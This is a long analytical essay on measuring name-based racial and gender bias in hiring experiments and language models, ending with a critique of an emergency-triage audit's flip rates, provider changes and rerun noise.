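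Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was still 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other features of the applications. Kline and colleagues then tested, separately for each race and sex, whether all 19 names had the same contact rate. None of the four tests found a statistically significant difference, and the smallest p-value was 0.24. For surnames, the smallest p-value in similar tests within each race was 0.13. Kline and colleagues conclude that distinctive names mainly convey race and gender to employers.

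The tests on first names included the nine Black women's names that had drawn significantly different responses from employers in Boston and Chicago. The earlier result may have been a false positive, or large companies hiring online may respond to names differently from employers who advertised in newspapers two decades earlier.

This is better evidence of equal treatment within groups than the earlier study provides, but it could easily miss small differences in any one group. With about 1,100 applications per name and a contact rate near 24%, each name's rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A rough calculation shows that a test on 19 such names has an 80% chance of detecting differences only if the names' true rates have a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, which is two-thirds of the racial gap.

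Pooling the groups gives a more precise estimate. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) estimated how much true contact rates vary across the 76 names, after removing sampling error. The standard deviation was 1.0 point across all names and 1.1 points across the four race and sex groups, and they infer that race and sex explain nearly all the variation. The true variation between groups can't exceed the total, but its estimate can when names within each group barely differ.

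The researchers also estimated the distribution of the names' contact rates without using the race labels. It had two large clusters, at 22.6% and 24.4%, close to the averages for Black and White names respectively. They then ranked the names, generally placing one above another only when the probability that it had the higher contact rate was at least 80%. The ranking had two grades, with White names making up 35 of the 53 in the higher grade and only 3 of the 23 in the lower one. Grades based on contact rates alone therefore matched much of the racial labelling, although the higher grade also included 18 Black names.

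### Whether employers were responding to social class

A Black-sounding name may suggest a poor family as well as a race. If employers reject Latoya because they assume she grew up poor, the gap between name pools at least partly measures a response to class. Class could explain some of the gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study. They obtained records of mothers' education for Massachusetts births from 1970 to 1986. About 92% of White babies with the names used in the experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 84% of all White babies. The figure was 61% for the Black women's names, compared with 70% for all Black girls. The Black men's names were close to the average for Black boys.

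The researchers tested whether class drives callbacks by comparing names of the same race and sex. If it does, names whose bearers have better-educated mothers should get more callbacks. The rank correlation between callbacks and mothers' education was negative in all four groups, from −0.03 for White men to −0.60 for Black men, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Of the nine Black women's names, women named Aisha had the best-educated mothers, and the name received the fewest callbacks.

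Bertrand and Mullainathan give other reasons to doubt the class explanation. Résumés with addresses in richer or more educated neighborhoods got more callbacks, but Black applicants benefited no more than White ones. If employers were inferring a poor background from Black names, an address that contradicted this should have narrowed the racial gap in callbacks. They also tested whether employers avoid unfamiliar names, and found that more common names did not systematically get more callbacks.

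The correlations are weaker evidence than their consistent sign suggests. With nine names, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. The callback rates are also very noisy, and sampling error pulls a correlation toward zero, so a real relationship with class would be hard to see. The two races' names also don't overlap in mothers' education. The lowest figure for a White name is 81%, for Carrie, and the highest for a Black name is 77%, so the study has no Black and White names with similar backgrounds to compare directly.

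The larger experiment addresses the noise, and it found no differences in how often employers contacted applicants with different names of the same race. Kline and colleagues reason that such differences would have appeared if employers cared about what names signal about family income and education, since both vary among names of the same race. They add that, in a survey by other researchers, perceptions of social class varied about as much among names of one race as between races. If employers have similar perceptions, they apparently didn't respond to those class differences.

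This argument counts against the idea that employers judge each name by its own class associations. Employers might still assume that everyone with a Black name is poor, since that would hurt all applicants with Black names equally. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that some other feature closely tied to race and sex could be the real cause. The distinction may matter little legally, because they expect courts to treat a claim that Black applicants are less productive on average as a pretext for illegal discrimination.

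### Submitting one file under every name

Researchers have to send each employer just a few different résumés under different names, because an employer would notice the same résumé under 36 names. A name's callback rate therefore depends partly on which jobs and résumés it happened to be paired with. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications to avoid detection and never used the same full name twice at one company.

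A model can receive the same file under every name, in separate sessions so that it has no memory of the other versions. This makes comparisons between names much more precise. Suppose 10% of files succeed and the auditor compares two names of the same race. If each name goes on its own 207 files, as in the 2004 study, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of 2.9 points. If both names go on the same 207 files, and they get different decisions on 3% of them, equally often in each direction, the standard error is 1.2 points. Reaching that precision with separate files would take six times as many files per name. The auditor can also rerun a file under the same name to measure how much the model's decisions vary by chance, whereas an employer answers each application only once.

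The greater precision makes it easier to detect small differences between same-race names, and there is reason to expect more of these differences in a model than in a labor market. The by-name rates in the larger experiment are averages over 108 companies, so opposite preferences can cancel, as they did with gender. Kline and colleagues found almost no average gap between men and women, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some favored men and others favored women. Individual names could show the same pattern, with one company preferring Greg and another preferring Todd. The experiment couldn't have detected this because each company received only about ten applications per first name.

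A single model is more like one company than like the average of 108. If it favors Todd over Greg, it does so in every file it screens, and the audit includes no other employer with the opposite preference to offset it. Even if employers as a whole treat the two names alike, an auditor still has to test whether a particular model does.

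## First names in early language models: label shuffling, name frequency and token length

Between 2019 and 2023, before audits of chatbots became common, several groups of researchers tested how language models respond to individual first names. The models were small by today's standards, but the studies showed that two name pools can differ in something other than the group, such as how rare the names are. Same-group swaps can't solve this problem.

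### Individual names and their famous bearers

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the name of a controversial public figure. They repeated this for a list of names, which they did not sort into groups. They scored every version with two classifiers that they did not identify, one for toxicity and one for sentiment. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

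Across the list of names, the standard deviation of a comment's toxicity scores averaged 0.022 to 0.025, depending on the source. For sentiment scores, which use a scale twice as wide, it averaged 0.070 to 0.083. Even small shifts can change a comment's label because many comments score near the cut-off. Prabhakaran and colleagues estimate that changing the name could flip the label of roughly 10 to 40% of the comments that the classifier calls toxic.

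They chose controversial people because a model was likely to have picked up associations with them, so ordinary names would probably produce less variation. Their list also mixes men and women, so the standard deviation already includes any response to gender and would not work as a baseline for a gender audit.

Language models can also associate a first name alone with a famous person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, tested this on several models that continue a text, including GPT, GPT-2, XLNet and TransformerXL. Given only the word "Donald", the largest version of GPT-2 assigned a 71% probability to "Trump" as the next word. Even after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was 34%. The original GPT, which was trained on fiction, never produced the surname of a person in the news from the first name alone.

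They also had each model write 50 continuations of "Donald is a" and of the same phrase with other common names. They then removed the names and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two same-gender names a text was about. For the largest GPT-2, the classifier's average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.92 for Donald and 0.97 for Bernie, compared with 0.55 for a typical name. An auditor who included Donald among White men's names would therefore partly measure what GPT-2 had learned about Donald Trump.

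The last experiment by Shwartz and colleagues resembles a same-group swap. They wrote 26 short reading-comprehension templates about two people, filled them with two names of the same gender, and then exchanged the names. The smaller version of RoBERTa, a Facebook model that researchers often adapt for answering questions, changed its answer in 15.7% of exchanges, and the larger version did so in 9.8%. In the five most sensitive templates, the smaller version changed its answer about half the time. But a version of the larger model trained on a different kind of question changed its answer in only 2.5% of exchanges. Same-group variation thus depends on the prompt and the model's training as well as on the names, so an auditor can't use a baseline from another task. The paired names matched only in gender, so some of the changes could reflect race.

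### SODAPOP: which wrong answers go with which names

In *SODAPOP*, An and colleagues examined whether such differences follow race and gender. They tested BERT, a 2018 Google model, after further training it on Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The model answered 60.5% of the original questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

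The researchers began with 50 situations, each followed by the question "How would you describe" the person. In one, Tanisha has made a career out of crafting furniture, and the correct answer is "dedicated to her dreams". A second model, RoBERTa, generated wrong answers, or *distractors*, such as "married to a farmer", by replacing up to three words or word fragments of the correct one. The researchers then put each of 220 names into the situations and paired the correct answer with two distractors, which produced 19.2 million questions.

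For each name and each word in the distractors, they calculated a *success rate*, the share of distractors containing the word that mislead the model when that name is in the question. If "violent" has a higher success rate with one name than with another, the model associates the word more strongly with the first name.

To compare two groups, they averaged a word's success rate over the names in each group and took the difference. They then shuffled whole names between the groups, keeping each name's questions together, and counted how often the shuffled difference was larger than the original. The table shows some of the results for 25 Black and 25 White women's names. The relative difference is the original difference divided by the mean of the two groups' success rates.

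| Word in the wrong answer | Misleads the model more often with | Relative difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| innocent | Black women's names | 6.0% | 0.00002 |
| violent | Black women's names | 3.9% | 0.00001 |
| outgoing | White women's names | 4.0% | 0.002 |
| funny | White women's names | 3.5% | 0.0001 |
| cook | White women's names | 3.2% | 0.29 |

Shuffling the group labels can distinguish between words with similar relative differences. The difference for "cook" is almost as large as the one for "funny", but 29% of random regroupings produce a larger one, because names within each group differ so much on that word. "Violent" has a similar relative difference, and almost no regrouping produces one as large.

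The analysis covered 443 words, so some low p-values would arise by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 443 gives a threshold of about 0.0001, which "innocent" and "violent" clearly meet and "outgoing" does not. The effects are also small. If "violent" misled the model 3% of the time on average, a relative difference of 3.9% would mean 3.06% for Black women's names and 2.94% for White women's. Differences were larger in one situation examined separately, where "vicious" and "brutal" misled the model about 7% more often with Black women's names, and "educated" did so more often with White women's names by a similar amount.

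An and colleagues also had an algorithm sort the names into two clusters based on each name's 443 success rates, without seeing the group labels. The clusters matched the groups for 90% of names when the groups were White and Black women, 98% when they were White women and White men, and only 58% when they were Black women and Black men. That 58% is barely above the match expected from meaningless clusters, which is about 55% with 50 names. This baseline is higher than the 50% the researchers give as the ideal because the clusters are unlabeled, and the scorer pairs them with the groups in whichever way matches more names.

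BERT separated White names from others much more clearly than it separated Black women's names from Black men's. Race could explain this pattern, but so could name frequency alone. The White women's list includes Amanda, Emily and Rachel, while the Black women's list includes Lashelle, Temeka and Teretha, which are much rarer.

### *Nichelle and Nancy*: separating race from token length

Rare names usually consist of more tokens. BERT has a single token for Nancy, for instance, but splits many less common names into several. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger tested whether token length could account for the differences between groups. They sorted names by race, gender and number of tokens, and took up to 30 for each combination. This gave 686 names for BERT and 608 for RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names differently from BERT.

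They reused the success rates from *SODAPOP*. In their example, 183 of the 5,457 distractors containing "violent" misled the model when the person was called Nichelle, a success rate of 3.4% (their paper misprints it as 3.28%). For BERT, each name had 736 such rates, one per word, which formed the name's *success-rate vector*. Two names have similar vectors if each word misleads the model about equally often for both.

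The test compares two sets of names at a time. An and Rudinger picked three names at random from each set and averaged their vectors to get a center for the set. They assigned every name to the nearer center and recorded the accuracy, meaning the share of names assigned to the right set. Then they pooled the names, divided them at random into two new sets of the same sizes, and repeated the procedure. The p-value is the share of 10,000 random divisions that gave higher accuracy than the original sets.

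The random divisions are a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, because the three names that define a center also count toward the accuracy. Each is likely to be close to an average that includes its own vector. With 30 names per set, this alone could raise the accuracy to about 55%. The increase would be much greater with seven names, the smallest set in the study. The same effect applies to the random divisions, so it doesn't distort the p-value.

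In BERT, nearly every pair of name sets was almost perfectly separable, usually with a p-value below 0.001. White and Black women's names separated completely even when all were single tokens. Names also separated by token length within one race and gender; for example, one-token Black women's names separated from three-token ones. One exception was one-token Asian names, for which the test did not separate men's names from women's. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed similar but weaker patterns.

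Race and token length therefore each have an effect in these models that the other doesn't explain away. But many tiny, consistent differences across 736 words can separate two sets completely, so near-perfect separation doesn't mean the difference is large. The accuracy also can't show which group the model associates with worse traits.

The comparison within groups does not fully isolate the effect of token length. An and Rudinger counted a name as Black if more than half of the people who bear it are Black. One-token names may tend to be close to that threshold and three-token names far above it, so differences between them could partly reflect how strongly the names are associated with race. One-token names are also more common in the text the models learned from. The researchers plotted the vectors by frequency and saw weak clustering, but they did not test the effect of frequency with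 token length held constant.

### Name frequency

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 American first names occur in the training text of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, or in reconstructions of it. The table shows the median count for each group in a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text.

| Group | Women's names | Men's names |
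|---|---|---|
| White | 2,142 | 13,593 |
| Black | 1,034 | 12,138 |
| Asian | 1,458 | 4,172 |
| Hispanic | 679 | 2,215 |

Frequency differs more between men's and women's names than between White and Black names of the same gender. It could easily distort a comparison between White men's and White women's names, whose median counts differ by a factor of six. It seems a weaker explanation for a gap between White and Black men's names, though audits usually pick names distinctive of one race, which may be much rarer than the median.

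Wolfe and Caliskan found that the rarer a minority name was, the more closely BERT associated it with unpleasant words (the rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49). They also argued that models overfit rare names, relying too heavily on the few contexts in which those names appeared. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reports that one of the correlations supporting the overfitting claim could not be shown once a coding error was fixed. The erratum doesn't affect the frequency counts or the association with unpleasant words.

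In *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) tested name frequency directly. They put the 200 most common and the 200 least common names from US birth records into Social IQa questions and compared the answers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each question, they calculated *agreement*, the probability that two names drawn at random from the same list get the same answer.

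After training on the task, all three models agreed less on rare names than on common ones. The relative differences were 1 to 2% but statistically significant. Differences between men's and women's names were below 1% and not significant. Within each gender, the effect of frequency was significant only in BERT and GPT-2 for men's names and only in RoBERTa for women's names. Rare names did not make the trained models significantly less accurate.

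Agreement is one minus the same-group flip rate, so the result means that same-group swaps change more answers in a pool of rare names than in a pool of common ones. An auditor who measures the baseline only with common White names will set it too low for comparisons with rarer Black names. Measuring the flip rate in both pools and averaging the two rates corrects this.

The contrast was extreme because the rare list included names such as Leuven and Windfield. Ordinary name pools would differ less. When Jeoung and colleagues examined GPT-2's internals, they also found that it splits rare names into two or more tokens, so their test can't separate the effects of frequency and token length.

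### When a pool differs in more than the group

A gap between groups can be larger than same-group variation even when the model isn't responding to group membership. Suppose a model ignores race but scores an application 3 points lower when the applicant's name has two tokens instead of one. An auditor who tests ten White and ten Black names could then find a gap between the groups only because their names differ in token length.

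| Pool | One-token names (score 70) | Two-token names (score 67) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8 | 2 | 69.4 |
| Black | 2 | 8 | 67.6 |

Two names from the same pool differ by 1.1 points on average, and two names from different pools by 2.0. Only about 1% of label shuffles put the White pool ahead by 1.8 points or more. Token length explains the gap, since one-token names score 70 in both pools, two-token names score 67 in both, and the White pool has more one-token names. An auditor who relied only on same-pool comparisons and label shuffling might mistake this effect for a response to race.

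Both checks work correctly, but neither can show why the pools differ. Adding more names from the same pools would only make the p-value smaller, because the new names would have the same imbalance. Social class can confound an audit in the same way.

Name frequency also affected results from an older method of measuring bias. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They used Word2Vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a list of numbers, to measure how much closer White names were to pleasant words than Black names were. An area's score had a correlation of 0.23 with its implicit bias against Black people, as measured by a psychological test. The correlation barely changed after controlling for income, education, population and region, but it fell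 to 0.06, which is not statistically significant, after controlling for how often Black names appeared in the tweets relative to White ones.

They explain that Word2Vec tends to place rare words near negative ones. Black names are rare on Twitter in places where few Black people live, so the method indicates prejudice there whether or not the tweets contain any. None of the five correlations they examined remained significant after they controlled for name frequency. However, the correlation with residential segregation weakened only from −0.19 to −0.12, so frequency may account for less of it than of the others.

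### Matching the pools

To fix this, auditors usually match the pools before the audit. They count how often each candidate name appears in a large body of text, count its tokens with the model's tokenizer, and keep only names that have a counterpart in the other pool with a similar frequency and the same number of tokens. If the gap persists, neither frequency nor token length can explain it. Auditors have to redo the matching for each model because tokenizers split names differently. Nancy, for example, is one token in BERT but two in RoBERTa and GPT-2. Frequency is harder to match because developers often don't release their training text, and even for the early models Wolfe and Caliskan had to rely partly on reconstructions.

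Matching also leaves fewer names to test. In the invented audit, the auditor can keep only two one-token and two two-token names from each pool, or eight of the original twenty. The gap disappears, as it should, but an audit with four names per pool could also miss a real gap.

An and Rudinger had the same difficulty, although they started with 5,748 names. They wanted 30 names for each combination and found the following numbers of one-token names for RoBERTa and GPT-2.

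| Group | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 24 | 12 |
| Asian | 23 | 10 |
| Hispanic | 9 | 8 |

An auditor who compares White and Black women using one-token names therefore has 12 names per pool. If names vary around their group average with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier calculations, the standard error of the gap is 1.2 points, compared with 0.67 for 40 names per pool. With eight names per pool, the number available for Hispanic women, it is 1.5. Matching on frequency as well would leave fewer names.

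The names left after matching may also be atypical. A Black woman's name that is common enough to be a single token may be one that many White women share, so it signals race less clearly. If the gap shrinks after matching, the auditor can't be sure whether matching removed a confound or weakened the racial signal. A regression that adjusts for frequency and token length keeps all the names, but where the pools barely overlap, it extrapolates to estimate, for example, how a very common Black woman's name would have scored.

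Whether to match name pools depends on the question. Matched pools help to show whether a model responds to race itself. But if a model marks down rare names and Black applicants have more of them, those applicants are still harmed, and the unmatched gap better measures that harm. An and Rudinger similarly say that finding token length to be the main cause would suggest technical fixes without resolving the concern about fairness.

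### A follow-up on newer models

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) examined some of the same properties in more recent small models but did not repeat the clustering test. They asked models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Alibaba which of two first names better filled the blank in a sentence, such as one about a person who has just turned 45. The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. With 30 sentences and 2,000 pairs of names per model, they collected 300,000 answers in total.

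The order of the two names had the largest effect on the choice. Among the names' properties, Bhetwal and colleagues rank gender first, then age, popularity and race. Their regression supports ranking popularity above race for three of the five models. The two effects are about equal in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and both are close to zero in Meta's Llama. They also say that all the models favor names associated with White people, but the coefficients for Llama and Google's Gemma are slightly negative.

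The paper's regression omits token length because it made no visible difference to which names the models chose. This is consistent with the results for BERT, because a list of the most popular names contains few of the rare, many-token names that An and Rudinger tested. Choosing a name for a sentence is also a different task from judging a person who already has a name. The paper's abstract mentions six models but its results cover five, and the sizes given for Llama and Gemma differ between the methods and the results. The paper offers some evidence that popularity still matters in newer models, but it can't show how much of a racial gap in a hiring or medical audit comes from name rarity.

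## Emergency triage: same-group swaps that change as many decisions as gender swaps

In EQUITRIAGE, an audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews ran a same-group swap and a gender swap on the same patient files, using much larger and newer models than BERT. For one model, the two swaps changed nearly the same number of decisions, but only the gender swap changed them mostly in one direction.

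Nurses in most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews used a Boston hospital's records to build 9,368 short patient files, each giving a name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The hospital's records contain no names, so they added first names from pools of 20, one pool for each combination of four races and two genders. They then made a second version of each file with the other gender and a name from the matching pool. For example, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, became DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same symptoms. They excluded 22 files with complaints specific to one sex, such as pregnancy, which left 9,346 pairs.

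Five models, run at a temperature of zero, assigned an urgency level to every file. Before running them, Young and Matthews decided to attribute a flip rate below 5% to random variation and to treat a rate above 15% as a sign of systematic bias.

### Flip rates and direction in five models

All five models exceeded the 5% threshold, and Young and Matthews concluded that all five are systematically sensitive to gender. They also calculated a female-to-male undertriage ratio, which is the number of flips in which the female version gets the less urgent level divided by the number in which the male version does. "Undertriage" here means only a less urgent level than the other version received, because nobody established which level was right.

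The table's last column, derived from the other two, gives the net share of pairs in which the female version came out less urgent.

| Model | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio | Net against women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

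DeepSeek's urgency rating flipped between the female and male versions in about 1,120 pairs. It rated the female version less urgent in roughly 766 and the male version less urgent in 356, a difference of 410 pairs, or 4.4% of all pairs. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, 95% of such audits would have between about 527 and 593 flips against women. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against the female version and 10 against the male one.

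The ratios for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral are consistent with no difference between the genders. Nemotron's ratio is the same as Mistral's but is significantly below 1, because it comes from more than 4,000 flips. Nemotron's asymmetry is small relative to its flip rate, as Young and Matthews note, but its net effect against men is about as large as Gemini's against women.

Random flips add about equally to both counts, so they pull the ratio toward 1 but mostly cancel out in the net figure. When the auditors asked DeepSeek to reason step by step before choosing a level, its flip rate rose to 57.5% and its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, even though the bias grew. The net share of pairs that went against women roughly doubled, to 8.6%, and the difference between the shares of women and men in the two most urgent levels rose from 2.4 to 7.5 points.

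### Keisha becomes Aaliyah

The main test changed both the name and the stated gender. To separate their effects, Young and Matthews ran further tests on DeepSeek and Gemini, the two models with the clearest bias against women. One test changed the gender and pronouns but kept the name, so that Keisha became a 59-year-old man. Another, the same-group swap, changed Keisha to Aaliyah.

| Model | What changed | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio | Net against women (points) |
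|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek | Name only, same group | 9.9% | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| Gemini | Name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | Name only, same group | 18.5% | 0.82 | −1.8 |

Replacing a patient's name with another from the same group, such as one Black woman's name with another, changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's decisions. Changing both name and gender changed 12.0%. The difference of 2.1 points is unlikely to be chance (the 95% interval is roughly 1.2 to 3.0, treating the two rates as independent), but the same-group swap still changed more than four-fifths as many decisions as the combined swap. The difference may not be entirely due to gender, because the combined swap alters more of the text.

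The direction of the flips gives a much clearer result. Same-group flips split almost evenly, about 467 to 458, while gender-only flips split about 628 to 400. The gender-only test introduces no new names, so an unusual name in one of the pools can't explain its result. The data support Young and Matthews's conclusion that stated gender alone is enough to bias DeepSeek.

The combined swap has a larger net effect than the gender-only swap, 4.4 points against 2.4. This may be because changing only the stated gender sends a mixed signal, since a man called Keisha still has a name that suggests a woman. The auditors did not test changing only the name to one from the other gender's pool, which would have helped to check this.

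### What the ratio means when gender stays the same

A female-to-male ratio makes sense when each pair has a female and a male version. In the same-group swap, both versions have the same gender, but Young and Matthews give no separate formula for this case. They say only that the ratio then measures "directional asymmetry within same-gender name substitutions" rather than bias between genders.

The simplest reading is that the same-group test kept the labels from the gender swap. Keisha's file, renamed Aaliyah, would then count as the male version, even though Aaliyah is also a woman. For a male patient, the renamed file would count as the female version. If so, the ratio should be close to 1 whenever decisions on the original and renamed files differ only by chance. With 925 flips, chance alone would keep it between about 0.88 and 1.14 in 95% of audits. DeepSeek's ratio of 1.02 is within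 that range, as expected from a working control.

DeepSeek could treat individual names differently even with a ratio near 1. It could consistently rate patients named Keisha as less urgent than patients named Aaliyah, and the effect would cancel because each name appears in some files as the original and in others as the replacement. Comparing average urgency by name would reveal such an effect, but the published results are not broken down by name.

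### Gemini's change of provider

Gemini's results are harder to explain because changing both gender and name flipped fewer decisions (11.7%) than changing only the gender (19.2%) or only the name (18.5%). When Young and Matthews submitted 500 files twice without any change, 2 of the 499 usable pairs differed (0.4%). They take this to confirm that the other flips come from changes in the text.

They interpret the pattern as an interaction in which a name that fits the stated gender reinforces it and stabilizes the model's decision, so the combined swap flips fewer decisions than the gender-only swap. They also infer that Gemini's bias against women arises only when name and gender change together, since neither change produces it alone. Gemini and DeepSeek would then have the same bias for opposite reasons.

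The stabilizing effect doesn't explain the result of the same-group swap. Aaliyah and Keisha fit a female patient equally well, so by this explanation swapping them should have changed few decisions, but it changed nearly as many as the mismatched names did.

A change of provider could explain both high rates. The auditors ran Gemini's main test on Ollama Cloud and its separate name and gender tests on OpenRouter, both of which offer models from many developers. They say they compared each new output with the model's decision on the original file. For each model, they report 28,038 outputs from these additional tests, exactly three for each of the 9,346 pairs (the third test removed both name and gender). That leaves no outputs for resubmitting the originals on OpenRouter. They therefore appear to have compared original decisions from Ollama Cloud with new ones from OpenRouter, so every flip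 rate in these tests would include any difference between the two services.

Young and Matthews disclose the change of provider and say that it may cause minor differences in behavior. Three features of the results suggest that it could account for most of the flips, a possibility they do not raise. Gemini's three additional tests change different things but have similar flip rates, between 18.0% and 19.2%. Those rates are well above the rate in the main test, in which both versions ran on Ollama Cloud. DeepSeek, which stayed on Ollama Cloud throughout, shows no such jump.

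Failed requests are a poor explanation for the flips. The gender-only test has the highest flip rate, but only one call to Gemini failed in it, while thousands failed at first and had to be repeated in the other two tests.

The 0.4% rerun rate does not rule out a provider effect either, because both runs used OpenRouter. Two services can each give stable answers and still disagree with each other. The auditors may already have the data to check this by comparing OpenRouter's decisions on the 500 rerun files with Ollama Cloud's decisions on the same files in the main test. If the provider change alone flips 15% of decisions, about 75 of the 500 should differ.

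The published figures also allow a rough comparison that avoids mixing providers. For each patient, OpenRouter produced one output with a new name and the original gender, and another with the original name and the other gender. Both tests compare these outputs with the same Ollama Cloud original, so subtracting the net effect of the name-only test from that of the gender-only test cancels the original out, as long as most flips are by one level and the ratio kept its labels as described above. The result is 0.0 minus −1.8, or a net 1.8 points against women, almost the same as the 1.7 points in the main test. Gemini may therefore respond to stated gender much as DeepSeek does, and the apparent interaction between name and gender may come from the switch of provider.

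### How serving a model differently changes its answers

A model with the same name and version can behave differently from one service to another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared outputs from 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024 with outputs from the original models released by Meta, and found a detectably different distribution in 11 of them. Providers may compress a model to save money, or train it further, without telling users. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that services offering the same open models also differ in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they handle errors, but did not compare the quality of the answers.

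In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured how often such technical choices change individual answers. He ran a small Qwen model on 3,380 test questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, always choosing the most likely next word. Whether the answer was correct changed for 1.4% of questions when he restarted the same setup, 1.7% when he submitted the questions in a different order, and 3.4% when he stored the model's intermediate results at lower numerical precision.

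Average accuracy hardly changed. The lower-precision version correctly answered 63 questions that one of the reference runs got wrong, and missed 61 that the same run got right. A provider could make the same change, check that accuracy was stable, and not notice that many individual decisions had flipped. An auditor who got the decision on the original case from one provider and the decision on the renamed case from another would attribute those flips to the name.

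Rane shows that the mechanism exists, but his flip rates are far below 18%, and he used a different model and different tasks. Lower precision is also an unlikely explanation for Gemini, because Google does not release the model's weights, so both services presumably pass requests on to Google. A difference in default settings or a model update between the two runs seems more plausible.

### The Blind prompt as an accidental rerun

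Young and Matthews also tested whether hiding demographic information reduces bias. Their "Blind" version deletes the line with the patient's name, age and gender, and replaces remaining gendered pronouns with "they" or "their". The complaint, vital signs, history and medications stay the same.

Those clinical details are the same in both members of a pair. The gender swap changes only the name, gender and pronouns, and the Blind version removes all three, so Keisha's file and DeShawn's file should become the same text. The auditors' description of the procedure and their printed example both support this, although they never say the two texts are identical. Unless their code left some difference, each Blind pair is an exact rerun, and the flip rate across these pairs measures rerun noise.

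| Model | Flip rate, full file | Flip rate, Blind | 95% interval for the Blind ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 0.71 to 2.20 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.82 to 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 0.89 to 1.13 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.84 to 1.04 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.94 to 1.04 |

The ratios fit this explanation. Two identical texts should get the less urgent level equally often, for a ratio of 1, and all five intervals include 1. Gemini's Blind flip rate of 0.5% is also very close to the 0.4% from its deliberate rerun, though the two figures come from different providers.

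Young and Matthews interpret most of these numbers as effects of a debiasing method. They report that blinding nearly eliminated Gemini's flips, left DeepSeek's unchanged and increased Nemotron's. They say that Gemini's remaining flips can't be distinguished from random variation, but they don't say this about the other models. If the blinded texts are identical, though, no model's remaining flips can be a response to gender.

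DeepSeek seems to change its decision on 11.9% of files even when nothing in them changes, so the 9.9% flip rate between Keisha and Aaliyah could be noise alone and isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to individual names. The same-group swap is still a valid baseline for the gender swap, because it includes whatever noise the model produces.

Nemotron's 63.5% is remarkably high for a model at a temperature of zero, since two random picks from three equally likely urgency levels would disagree 67% of the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two reasons why hosted models vary even without random sampling. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculations for each one. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. In a long answer, a tiny numerical difference can change one word and,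 as a result, the text that follows. In Rane's example, two answers to a math problem match for almost half their length, until one includes an extra word and ends with 13 instead of 26.

These effects were small in Rane's experiment, so they may not be enough to explain Nemotron's results. The service might not have applied the temperature setting, or the stripped files might have been very hard for the model to judge. Nemotron's agreement with the nurses' decisions fell by about half when the auditors removed the demographic line.

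The third additional test, which removed name and gender but kept age, has a related problem. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 in this test and fell to 1.00 when the auditors also removed age. Young and Matthews conclude that age, alone or together with the clinical details, accounts for the rest of the bias. However, the gender swap never changes a patient's age, so the two members of a pair would be identical in this test too, and a model couldn't use age to tell them apart.

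The two ratios come from different comparisons. For the Blind version, the auditors compared the two stripped files with each other. For the version that kept age, they compared one stripped file with the original, which still stated the patient's name and gender. We would expect a ratio above 1 in the second comparison if DeepSeek rates a file as less urgent when it describes a woman than when it states no gender, so that ratio does not show that gender bias remains after gender is removed.

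### A fixed threshold against measured baselines

The Blind results suggest that 5% was a poor estimate of random variation for most of these models. It was about ten times too high for Gemini, so the auditors could have dismissed a real 3% response to gender as noise. It was too low for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, which exceeded it even when the text apparently did not change. Only GPT-4.1-Nano, at 4.8%, was close to it.

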